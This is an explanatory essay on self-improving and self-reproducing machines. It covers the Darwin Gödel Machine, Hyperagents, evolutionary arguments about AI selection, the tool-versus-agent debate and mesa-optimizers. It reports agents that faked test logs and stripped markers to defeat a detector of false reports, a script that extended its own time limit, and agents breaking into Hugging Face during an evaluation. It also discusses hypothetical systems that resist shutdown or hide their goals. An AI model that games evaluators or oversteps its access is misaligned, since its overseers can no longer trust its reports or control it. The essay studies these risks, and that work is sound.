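In John von Neumann's scheme for self-reproducing machines, a machine can build one more complex than itself without a person's help during construction. Part A builds whatever a description specifies, part B copies the description, and part C controls them both. If they are given φ(A + B + C + D), a description of all three parts plus a further machine D, the result is: A + B + C + φ(A + B + C + D) → A + B + C + D + φ(A + B + C + D). The new machine includes D, which its parent lacked, and has a copy of the description, so it can reproduce in turn. The scheme takes the first machine, its description and a supply of parts as given, so people may still have to provide them.

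The new machine has a part that its parent lacked, and its own offspring will have it too. They will also inherit random changes to the description of D.

Von Neumann cared more about machines building more complex machines than about machines copying themselves, since even crystals do that. He wrote in 1949 that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, but that above it the process "can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex than itself (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012).

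His argument leaves open what D does, and the machine would reproduce equally well whether the designer would love or hate the device. The design also assumes a plentiful supply of parts. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, points out that physical self-reproduction involves difficulties that a program copying itself inside a computer does not face.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener proposed an electrical method for copying what an unknown circuit does without opening it. The method feeds the same random noise into the unknown circuit and one circuit from a standard kit, multiplies their outputs and averages the product over time.

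Suppose the unknown circuit's output is 3u + 2v, where u and v are the outputs of two standard circuits. The kit is designed so that u² and v² each average 1 and uv averages 0. The average of (3u + 2v) × u is then 3, and the average of (3u + 2v) × v is 2. No person needs to read these measurements or understand the circuit, because the averages can directly set the dials on a second set of standard circuits, which then behaves like the unknown one.

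If a dial ends up at 2.97 instead of 3, the next copy will start from 2.97. Wiener pointed out that this gives machines inherited variation, and so "a kind of evolution through natural selection". Earlier in the book, he had said that natural selection also requires some variants to survive better than others, but he did not explain what would decide which machines survive.

In the book, Wiener also asks whether a creator can play a meaningful game against his own creature, as God does against the Devil in the Book of Job. He concludes that a creator can, because Samuel's checkers program beat Samuel.

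### The robot and its sleeping owner

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) contains a thought experiment about a creature like this. Suppose you want to see the 25th century and the only way is to sleep in a capsule until then. The capsule needs protection and a supply of energy. A fixed building would be useless if the local conditions changed, so you put the capsule inside a robot that can move around, find energy and avoid danger. You will be asleep and can't foresee everything the robot will meet, including other people's robots competing for the same supplies, so it must work out its own lesser goals and revise them as it goes.

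The robot's goals all derive from yours. Samuel would have concluded that they are really your intentions, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them. Dennett replied that, by this reasoning, human purposes are not our own either. In the view popularized by the biologist Richard Dawkins, natural selection built human bodies as vehicles for protecting and spreading genes, so our purposes are derived too.

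Samuel said that his opponents must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are mechanical. Dennett rejects magic and accepts that people are mechanical, in a broad sense, but denies that this makes their will an illusion.

In the LessWrong discussion, JoshuaZ used contraception to question what counts as a bug. It is also a good test of whether an origin controls what comes later, because it shows how far present aims can depart from their origin. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex because sex led to reproduction. People who use contraception still have that desire, and nothing in them has malfunctioned, but they can satisfy it without reproducing.

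The comparison is imperfect because natural selection has no intentions for contraception to defeat, whereas 2x defeated the intentions of the designer searching for x² + x. Natural selection also takes many generations to respond, while a designer could check on a robot every morning and correct it. Dennett's sleeper has given up that chance, and the dependence has reversed, since the sleeper now relies on the robot to stay alive.

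### Origin, steering and upkeep

Samuel's regress correctly implies that if a person started the chain, every machine in it depends on a person for its existence, even after a million generations. But this dependence is no safeguard, because it would hold equally for an obedient machine and for one that nobody could stop.

The human contribution needed at the start can also be very small. In the experiments on random programs by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, people supplied a computer, a programming language and a rule for joining programs together. They did not write a self-copying program or instructions for making one.

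To show that machines depend on people for steering, the regress needs the extra premise that each machine passes on whatever allows people to direct it. If the first machine obeys a stop command but builds a second that does not, people can still stop the first, but doing so will not stop the second. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in an automatically steered car on its first trial unless it had a handle for taking over. A handle in the factory that built the car would not let him take over while it was moving.

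Machines differ in how much they depend on people for upkeep. Programs need electricity, chips and somewhere to run, and for now people provide all of these. This gives people some leverage, but stopping a program can be harder than just unplugging it. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a worm, a self-copying program, onto the early internet. It copied itself far more than he had intended, and thousands of computers slowed down or stopped. The worm depended entirely on other people's computers, but their owners had not agreed to run it and at first did not know what it was. People who rely on a machine may also be unwilling to cut off its supplies, as in the case of Dennett's sleeper, who would die if somebody unplugged the robot.

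### What survives a hundred generations

People could try to keep control of a long chain by giving the first machine an instruction, such as "obey the stop command", and having every machine pass it on. Suppose that a machine passes the instruction on correctly 99% of the time, and that a line which loses it never gets it back. After 100 generations, the proportion that still has it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

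So 99% reliability leaves only about 37% of the lines with the instruction, and after 1,000 generations almost none would have it.

Error correction changes this dramatically. Let each machine carry three copies of the instruction, and let the builder restore all three to whatever the majority say. If copies go wrong independently, the instruction is lost only when at least two of them fail in the same generation, which has a probability of

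3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

Now about 97% of lines still have the instruction after 100 generations. Five copies raise this to 99.9%.

These figures are for machines that gain nothing by losing the instruction. The last column shows the result if machines without it instead leave 10% more offspring, perhaps because they don't spend time waiting for people's approval.

| Copies of the instruction | Still present after 100 generations, with no advantage to losing it | Still present if machines without it leave 10% more offspring |
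| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 37% | 0.03% |
| Three | 97% | 2% |
| Five | 99.9% | 42% |

Error correction makes it rare for a machine to lose the instruction, but selection then multiplies the few that do. With a reproductive advantage of 10% per generation, their numbers relative to the other machines grow by a factor of nearly 14,000 after 100 generations.

Computers copy files almost perfectly, so ordinary copying errors are a smaller danger to a program than the changes it makes when it rewrites itself. Such a program is supposed to change, and a majority vote among old copies would block improvements along with mistakes. Some other check has to separate the two. A test that rejected every machine without the instruction would keep the figure at 100% in both columns, as long as the machines could not alter the test.

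### A program that rewrites itself

The chains that researchers have built are much shorter than this. The best known is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which the paper describes as a relaxed version of the Gödel machine, an idea by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The Gödel machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the newer system tries the change and measures the result.

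It evolves coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools and instructions for working on software. The first agent could do only two things besides call its model, which were to run commands and to view or edit files. Each round then works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors those with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
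2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and then more if it does well enough.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model did not change during these runs. The agents improved by viewing files a few lines at a time, replacing small pieces of text instead of whole files, and making several attempts and choosing the best one.

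The improvements carried over to another model. The SWE-bench agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent using the same model. The researchers also ran a version in which the first agent wrote all the changes. The agents in that version improved early on, but progress soon slowed, which suggests that the later agents in the main run were better at making improvements as well as at solving the tasks.

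The archive also mattered. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their parents, so a system that kept only its current best agent would have discarded them.

The agents sometimes reported work they had not done. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes an agent that produced a fake log showing that its software tests had run and passed, when they had never run. The log then became part of the text the language model read, and the agent proceeded as if its code had passed.

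The researchers tried to fix this with the same evolutionary process. They added markers to the text around real tool use, and a scoring function that used the markers to detect false reports. Many of the resulting agents addressed the problem. But some variants removed the markers, although the instructions explicitly forbade this. One of them got a perfect score because the scoring function could no longer detect false reports.

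This was interference with the evaluator, and it also shows how a chain of machines can become harder to steer while people can still shut it down. Wiener had argued that stopping a machine in time requires both a way to stop it and the knowledge that something is wrong. The researchers could always stop the system, but in those variants their detector no longer showed that something was wrong. They discovered the problem because the system kept a record of every change to every agent.

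Zhang and colleagues suggest giving future systems a part that can evaluate and halt the rest but that the rest cannot modify. Lenat arrived at a similar solution for Eurisko about 40 years earlier, after one of its heuristics began assigning itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

### Editing the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its tools and working methods, but not the procedure each parent agent followed to analyze its record and decide what to improve. People had written that procedure for coding, where an agent that gets better at the task should also get better at editing its own code. It would not work for poetry, for example, because getting better at writing poems does not make an agent better at programming.

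Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made the improvement procedure editable as well. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the job, with a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. This is very close to Samuel's prediction of a program that modifies the way it modifies its rules.

On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the earlier system; their score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The researchers also tried two other kinds of task, predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper and writing the scoring rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. They ran every method five times, and the table gives the median scores on tasks that the search had not used.

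| System | Predicting decisions on papers | Writing scoring rules for a robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored zero on the papers because it did not give its answers in the required format, which makes the later gains look bigger than they were. The researchers note that learning the format accounts for part of the improvement. Accepted and rejected papers seem to have been about equally common, so random guesses in the right format would have scored around 0.5. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant, but hyperagents matched that system without people having to adapt the improvement procedure to each task.

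During the search, the agents wrote scoring rules to make a robot walk forward. In the final test, they had to write a rule that would get the robot's body as high as possible. A robot can do fairly well at this without jumping, by standing up straight, as Krcah's towers did when he tried to evolve jumping. The hyperagents almost always wrote rules that made the robot jump, whereas the hand-adapted system's rules often only made it stand.

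A separate experiment tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements. The researchers took hyperagents evolved on the paper and robot tasks and gave them an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to produce a better grader and could not change itself during those rounds.

| What the researchers transferred | Median gain in grading score after 50 rounds |
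| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 |
| The meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, so the system had learned something general about how to improve programs. It kept a record of which generations did best and left notes for later generations, though nobody had told it to do either. In one note, it wrote that a recent version had overcorrected and now accepted 94% of papers, and it proposed stricter criteria for rejecting them.

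The advantage shrank when both kinds of agent had more time and could keep editing their meta agents. After 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents had a median score of 0.64 and those starting from scratch had 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The earlier experience clearly gave the search a head start, but it may not have raised its final score.

These results are hard to reconcile with Samuel's claim that people need to understand more than the machines they instruct. The researchers deliberately made the first hyperagent simple, and it developed methods they had not specified. Samuel could reply that the language model had learned from a vast amount of human writing, which includes plenty of advice about keeping records. That is true, but then the "somebody" who showed the machine how to proceed is millions of people, most of whom did not know they were doing so.

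### What people still fixed

Both systems left important parts in human hands:

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tools, prompts and working methods | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for deciding what to improve | Fixed | Editable |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
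| Computing power, time limits and isolation | Fixed | Fixed |

People therefore still steered both systems through the scores and the choice of parents, and they fully controlled the systems' upkeep. Keeping the language model unchanged also limited how far either system could get, because none of the agents could train a better one. Hiding the test tasks stopped the agents from copying the answers, but the hyperagents' developers point out that an agent could still game the scores used during the search.

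None of these limits is permanent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related designs that set different limits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the success of an agent's whole line of descendants to guide its search, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem.

The evidence doesn't yet show improvement that keeps speeding up by itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, concludes that current systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. But it finds that existing studies do not establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". It names feedback quality, interactions between changes and the need for independent checks among the main constraints.

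At AI companies, machines help build machines, but people are still involved in many of the steps. Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026) takes its headline figure from a securities filing by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. According to the filing, the amount of code per engineer per day was also over 45 times its 2024 level. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. It based this estimate on ratings by its own models.

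Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, while engineers increasingly direct and review its work. People also supervised the research that Claude led. But an engineer who needed one hour to check a day's code in 2024 would need more than 45 hours to check a day's code now at the same pace, so the engineer must rely on tests, sampling, or other models for much of the checking. People can therefore keep the authority to direct the work while having much less information to guide their decisions.

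Wiener worried that people would hand over decisions for a less practical reason. He thought some people admire machines partly because they can shift responsibility for a dangerous choice onto a machine with "a presumed objectivity". People in charge who would rather not have control could give it up without a struggle.

### Who does the selecting

In the table of instructions passed down a chain, the outcome depended mostly on whether machines that lost the instruction left more offspring. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will often reward such changes. AI systems meet the usual conditions for natural selection because they differ from one another, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some spread more than others. Hendrycks expects companies and armed forces that hold back to lose ground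 to rivals that give their systems more freedom. He thinks this will produce systems with selfish traits, meaning traits that help a system spread at the expense of others, including people, whether or not the system feels selfish.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this argument ignores who does the selecting. Wild animals that are too docile may not survive, but people bred wolves into dogs by favoring the docile ones. AI developers also choose which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient ones. Even a fiercely competitive market does not by itself favor selfish machines if customers want helpful ones.

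An equation from the geneticist George Price makes the disagreement more precise. If offspring inherit a trait exactly, its average level z̄ changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the amount of the trait that a system has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

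Suppose half of all systems resist being switched off. If developers make three copies of each compliant system and one of each resistant system, the resistant share falls from 50% to 25% in one generation. But if the resistant systems behave well in tests and customers prefer their work, developers could make three copies of each of those and one of each compliant system, and the resistant share would rise to 75%. Either outcome is consistent with natural selection.

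Boudry and Friederich are right that people do most of the selecting for now. But breeders select for traits they can see, and other traits come with them. Breeding pugs for flat faces, for example, also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. The variants of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers did well for a similar reason, since the score rewarded an absence of detected false reports, even if undetected ones remained. Domestication is a good model for AI development only to the extent that developers can check the traits they care about.

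Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "went feral" and reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger. Agents in the two self-rewriting systems could not easily do this, because an agent had descendants only if code outside its control picked it as a parent. The hyperagents' developers kept that code fixed in their main experiments, partly for safety. But they have begun testing versions that can edit it, which they consider a promising direction. An agent with this ability could leave more descendants by changing how parents are chosen, as well as by getting better at its task.

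## Whether calling a program a tool removes the problem

People may be able to avoid most of the trouble with evolved programs by building only tools, which return answers for a person to use, and no agents, which act in the world towards a goal. An evolved program that only prints an answer cannot rewrite the rule that picks parents, or do anything else until somebody uses the answer. If a search for x² + x returns x + x, a person can try it at x = 3, see that it gives 6 instead of 12, and throw the program away.

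### Displaying an answer instead of acting on it

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that researched how to make highly intelligent machines safe. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

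Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ in only one step. Both first calculate which action would do best by some measure, given the data they have. A tool then displays that action, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought such a tool might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason it would trick anyone, because neither step includes an instruction to get its suggestion accepted.

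He also answered some likely objections. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it. People who wanted a better tool could run a self-improvement process for a fixed number of rounds and get a new tool at the end. If somebody built a dangerous agent anyway to get ahead of rivals, he thought security measures were the way to stop them.

Classic genetic programming seems to fit the description of a tool well, since it returns its best program and stops. People have caught many exploits at that point. The physicists rejected a result that put all the carbon atoms in the same place, and NASA's engineers measured their evolved antenna before launch.

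Google Maps can score a route without driving it, but a program search usually has to run a program to score it, so candidate programs act before anyone has seen them. One program deleted GenProg's answer files during its test, and the AI Scientist's script relaunched itself in the middle of a run. Inspecting the final answer would have been too late to prevent either. Program search therefore needs an isolated evaluation in addition to the check of the result that Karnofsky proposes.

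### Bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in more detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that even extremely capable AI could take the form of many services, each with a limited task, and that some of these services could develop new ones. *Book Review* (2019), a summary on the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates this with Google Translate and AlphaGo, which were separate systems because nobody had a reason to write one that did both jobs. This example is less convincing now that a single language model can translate, write code and give medical advice.

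Drexler's own argument holds up better because he wanted to limit the system's task rather than its knowledge. A translation service takes in text, returns a translation, and stops. Knowing chemistry helps it translate a chemistry paper. If developers optimize the service for quality and low cost, any computation it uses for something else counts against it. Drexler concluded that strong optimization can make a system's behavior narrower and safer.

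This is true of activities that use resources without improving the score. An exploit does improve the score, so the same pressure favors it.

Drexler also explained how to get advice that doesn't manipulate the person receiving it. Suppose a system can offer a client either of two plans, and that a plan is worth nothing if the client rejects it:

| Plan | Chance that the client accepts | Value if accepted | Chance × value |
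| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound but unappealing | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Appealing but mediocre | 90% | 5 | 4.5 |

If developers optimize the advice for the results it produces, the system offers the mediocre plan, and it would score even better if it could flatter or frighten the client into accepting. If they instead optimize for results *given that the client accepts*, only the third column matters, so the system offers the sound plan and gains nothing from persuasion.

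Drexler conceded that companies competing for customers might prefer the seductive version. He also noted that his method does not by itself exclude options that meet the client's objective in a perverse way, so somebody has to spot those when assessing the options.

He thought people would be good at this, at least in engineering design. In his scheme, people discuss what they want, the system turns it into a specification, and a search generates, simulates and scores designs. People then look at the results and revise the specification. He called their oversight a source of value because finding out what people want is part of the job. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve worked in much the same way. They knew what they wanted, so they could see where the score failed to capture it.

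### Plans that nobody foresaw

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a tool that only answers questions could still be dangerous. To answer a hard question it has to search, and a powerful search can find a plan that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. He used evolved hardware as evidence that even simple searches do this. *Animals vs Robots*, from How We Get To Next, recommends using one of his examples, the evolved radio, to explain the issue to people outside the field.

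Karnofsky's defenders can reply that a plan on a screen harms nobody, and that the experimenters discovered what the radio was doing before anyone relied on it. This reply is good when a bad plan looks bad or fails an easy test. It is weaker when the plan is for, say, a drug that passes every trial and causes harm 20 years later. Bostrom's examples show that a search can surprise people, but not how often a surprising plan would also get past a careful reader.

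Bostrom also worried about what software might do while it is still searching for a plan. Software that searches intelligently may have to manage its own search, for instance by finding more computing power. The AI Scientist's attempt to extend its time limit was a minor case of this.

### Choosing what to show

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky that the second step, displaying the answer, was much harder than it sounded. Even Google Maps does not check every possible route. It uses shortcuts to find a good one quickly, and the shortcuts partly determine which route it finds. A tool that answered harder questions would have to choose which plans to consider, which ones to show and how to describe them. Each choice needs a criterion, and somebody would have to turn an instruction like "summarize this in a user-friendly way" into code.

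*Tools versus agents*, another response to Karnofsky, imagines asking a tool how to prevent human suffering. The tool offers two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everybody young and immortal. Anyone can choose correctly between those two, but a real list could be so long that a reader would never reach the good plans. The tool would therefore have to shorten the list, and its rule for doing so could leave out the good plans.

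People may also be unable to check the plan they do see. Yudkowsky gave the example of a DNA sequence that supposedly makes a protein that cures cancer, when nobody can work out for themselves what shape the protein will take. (Programs such as AlphaFold can now predict many protein shapes, but then people are using one tool to check another.)

Requiring explanations that people can understand adds another score. In an example that Yudkowsky adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool predicts certain death. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the prediction accurate and eliminates the disease at no cost.

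Karnofsky answered that ordinary software developers deal with such problems all the time. They build displays that show why a program makes its recommendations, and they correct the program when the reasons look wrong. Yudkowsky doubted that this would continue to work, and pointed out that the winning entry in a competition to predict film ratings for Netflix had blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky guessed that its developers could still see quite well why it made its recommendations. Neither settled how much such displays can explain.

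Much depends on how easy the answer is to check. FunSearch's cap sets were easy to check, but GenProg's patches were harder. Of the 110 patches that actually passed their tests, only five were correct. A reviewer who recognized all five and caught 90% of the bad ones would still approve about ten bad patches, so two-thirds of the approved patches would be wrong. To approve only about one bad patch, the reviewer would have to catch 99% of them.

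The calculation assumes that the reviewer sees each patch once. If the designer sends rejected patches back and keeps searching until the reviewer approves one, the reviewer becomes part of the evaluator, and the search will find patches with flaws the reviewer tends to miss. The robot hand that seemed to grasp an object succeeded this way, because its score came from people's judgments.

A reviewer can also wrongly reject a good solution. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, on the program's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move broke so many conventions that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. If a cautious expert had been able to veto moves, AlphaGo would probably have played something more ordinary.

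### Why tools become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not keep programs as tools, even if tools are safer. Google Maps users, for example, want to be at their destination, and directions are the best substitute until a car can drive them there.

Having a person approve every step also takes time, and this matters more as the software gets faster. Suppose a program takes a minute to produce a decision and a person takes a minute to approve it. If the program becomes 100 times faster, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast, because the person now accounts for 99% of the time. A trading firm that wants to act within microseconds cannot wait for a person's approval.

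People who work with a program may eventually make its results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

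Drexler replied that speed matters much more for some decisions than for others. Missile defense and financial trading may need automatic responses, but a national strategy can wait while people think. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and the people in charge have strong reasons to keep the choice for themselves. He added that people can set goals for a process and monitor it from outside without approving each step, so oversight need not slow it down. But monitoring gives people less control than approval does. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour when faulty software placed orders faster than the staff could work out what was wrong.

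Karnofsky claimed that practically all software is, or can be, a tool. Yudkowsky answered that cars adjust their fuel mixture and computers rearrange their memory without the user's approval. Developments since then have mostly favored Branwen. The coding systems of 2026 routinely run commands and edit files on their own. People kept the strategic decisions, as Drexler expected, but gave up much of the rest with little resistance.

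Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. For example, finding the temperature at which a circuit fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range, would take on the order of a thousand random tests. A system that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs only ten, because 2¹⁰ is just over 1,000.

This is a real advantage, but choosing the next temperature to test is a very mild kind of agency. Karnofsky was willing to let a tool collect data through a short list of safe actions. Branwen even counts it as an action when a network selects which parts of its input to focus on. That definition makes it easy to show that agency is useful, but most of the agency it covers is harmless.

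He adds a short proof that the best agent can always match the best tool, since an agent could choose to only answer questions. The proof holds if "best" means the highest score. But an agent has more ways to raise the score than a tool does, and some of those may be exploits.

### Programs that search for themselves

Karnofsky assumed that programmers know what measure their tool uses to rank its options. If a search produced the tool, they may not know the measure.

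*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by some objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. GenProg's patches likewise did no searching of their own. A program that is found by search and also does its own searching is a learned optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. The paper's main natural example is the human brain, which evolution produced but which pursues its own aims.

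The program's objective can differ from the score that selected it. Suppose a search rewards programs for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. A program that looks for doors and one that looks for red things will earn the same score. In a new maze with a blue door and a red chair, the second program will skillfully make its way to the chair. The problem is the same as when x² + x is tested at only two points, except that here the tests don't show which goal the program pursues.

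The score can therefore differ from the designer's intention, as in all the earlier exploits, and the program's own objective can differ from the score. A perfect evaluator removes the first difference but not the second, because it can check only what a program does in the cases it tests. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep as many dusty floors as possible. It cleans well in training, but later learns that it can scatter the dust and sweep the same floor again.

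When would a search select such a program? Tic-tac-toe doesn't call for one, since a few fixed rules are enough to play it perfectly. The main condition that Hubinger and colleagues suggest is variety. Suppose the training covers N kinds of maze, each of which needs a different strategy. The outer search has P bits of selection to spend, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. It can spend them on tuning the program for each kind of maze, or on building a program that searches for itself. If a program that can do x bits of its own searching costs f(x) bits to find, the selection applied to each maze is

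(P − f(x)) / N + x.

The tuning effort is spread across all the mazes, but the program can use its whole ability to search on whichever maze it is in. If P is 1,000 and each bit of internal search uses 100, the program can do at most ten bits of searching.

| Kinds of maze | Everything spent on tuning | Everything spent on internal search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 bits per maze | 10 bits per maze |
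| 100 | 10 bits per maze | 10 bits per maze |
| 1,000 | 1 bit per maze | 10 bits per maze |

With these numbers, internal search is the better choice once there are more than 100 kinds of maze. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it explains why a varied task would favor programs that search.

A preference for short programs should have a similar effect. A general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one very long maze. Penalizing slow programs has the opposite effect, because searching takes time. A learned optimizer also has to be reachable through small improvements, and half a search procedure may be useless.

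These conditions give the tool position some support. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training many narrow services, as Drexler proposed, might make learned optimizers less likely than training one general system. But if a learned optimizer does arise inside a tool, removing the instruction to act no longer guarantees honest answers. The programmers can be sure that the tool only displays its options, but they can't be sure what criterion it used to rank them. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a system capable enough to behave well during training so that it can pursue some other goal afterwards.

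They presented this as theory, and wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous learned optimizers. Researchers have since found clear evidence of learned planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a neural network that learned to play Sokoban without a built-in planning procedure. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The researchers found plans represented inside the network, followed how they formed, and showed that altering them changed what the network did. The network's planning method resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at the same time. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to play better when given extra time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025)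 gives another account of how a Sokoban network plans.

So a search can produce a program that plans even if nobody wrote a planner. But these experiments tested for planning, not for goals that conflict with the training reward. A network that plans how to push boxes may not want anything in the ordinary sense, and it can do little damage.

Language models are harder to classify. Branwen writes that tools behaving like agents seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, turned out to be good at imitating agents. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, a very tool-like task, but much of that text was by or about people pursuing goals.

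### Exploits without agents, and agents with exploits

A program does not have to be an agent to exploit its score. The formula 2x has no goals, and neither do evolved circuits. Calling a program a tool therefore does not make its answer the right one.

The other claim, that agency makes exploits more dangerous, is correct. What an exploit can reach depends partly on the program's access. A random edit can delete an answer file if the program has permission to delete it. But suppose the answers are on another computer, and reaching them requires finding a password, logging in and searching for the right file. The early steps don't improve the score, so blind variation would almost never complete the whole sequence. A system that plans can take steps that don't immediately improve the score, so it can find exploits that selection alone would miss.

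In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored ("Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", August 2026). The files that GenProg deleted also concerned scoring, but GenProg never reached anything outside its own test.

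This difference in reach is the best reason to keep the distinction. To decide whether a system is a tool, a designer has to ask what it can affect, how many steps it can take alone and who sees the result first. Where people have time to check an answer and know how to check it, leaving out the instruction to act takes little effort and prevents a lot of harm. It also keeps the program dependent on a person to steer it, since nothing happens until that person agrees. That person may have bad intentions, though, and Bostrom warned that even a question-answerer that worked perfectly would give its owners enormous power.

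The distinction is least useful when many people follow the same tool. Google Maps doesn't drive the cars, and drivers can ignore it. But if it sends thousands of them down the same side street, the street jams, and Branwen notes that Los Angeles residents have complained about navigation apps for similar reasons. A driver checking whether the suggested route looks sensible can't see how many others have received the same suggestion.
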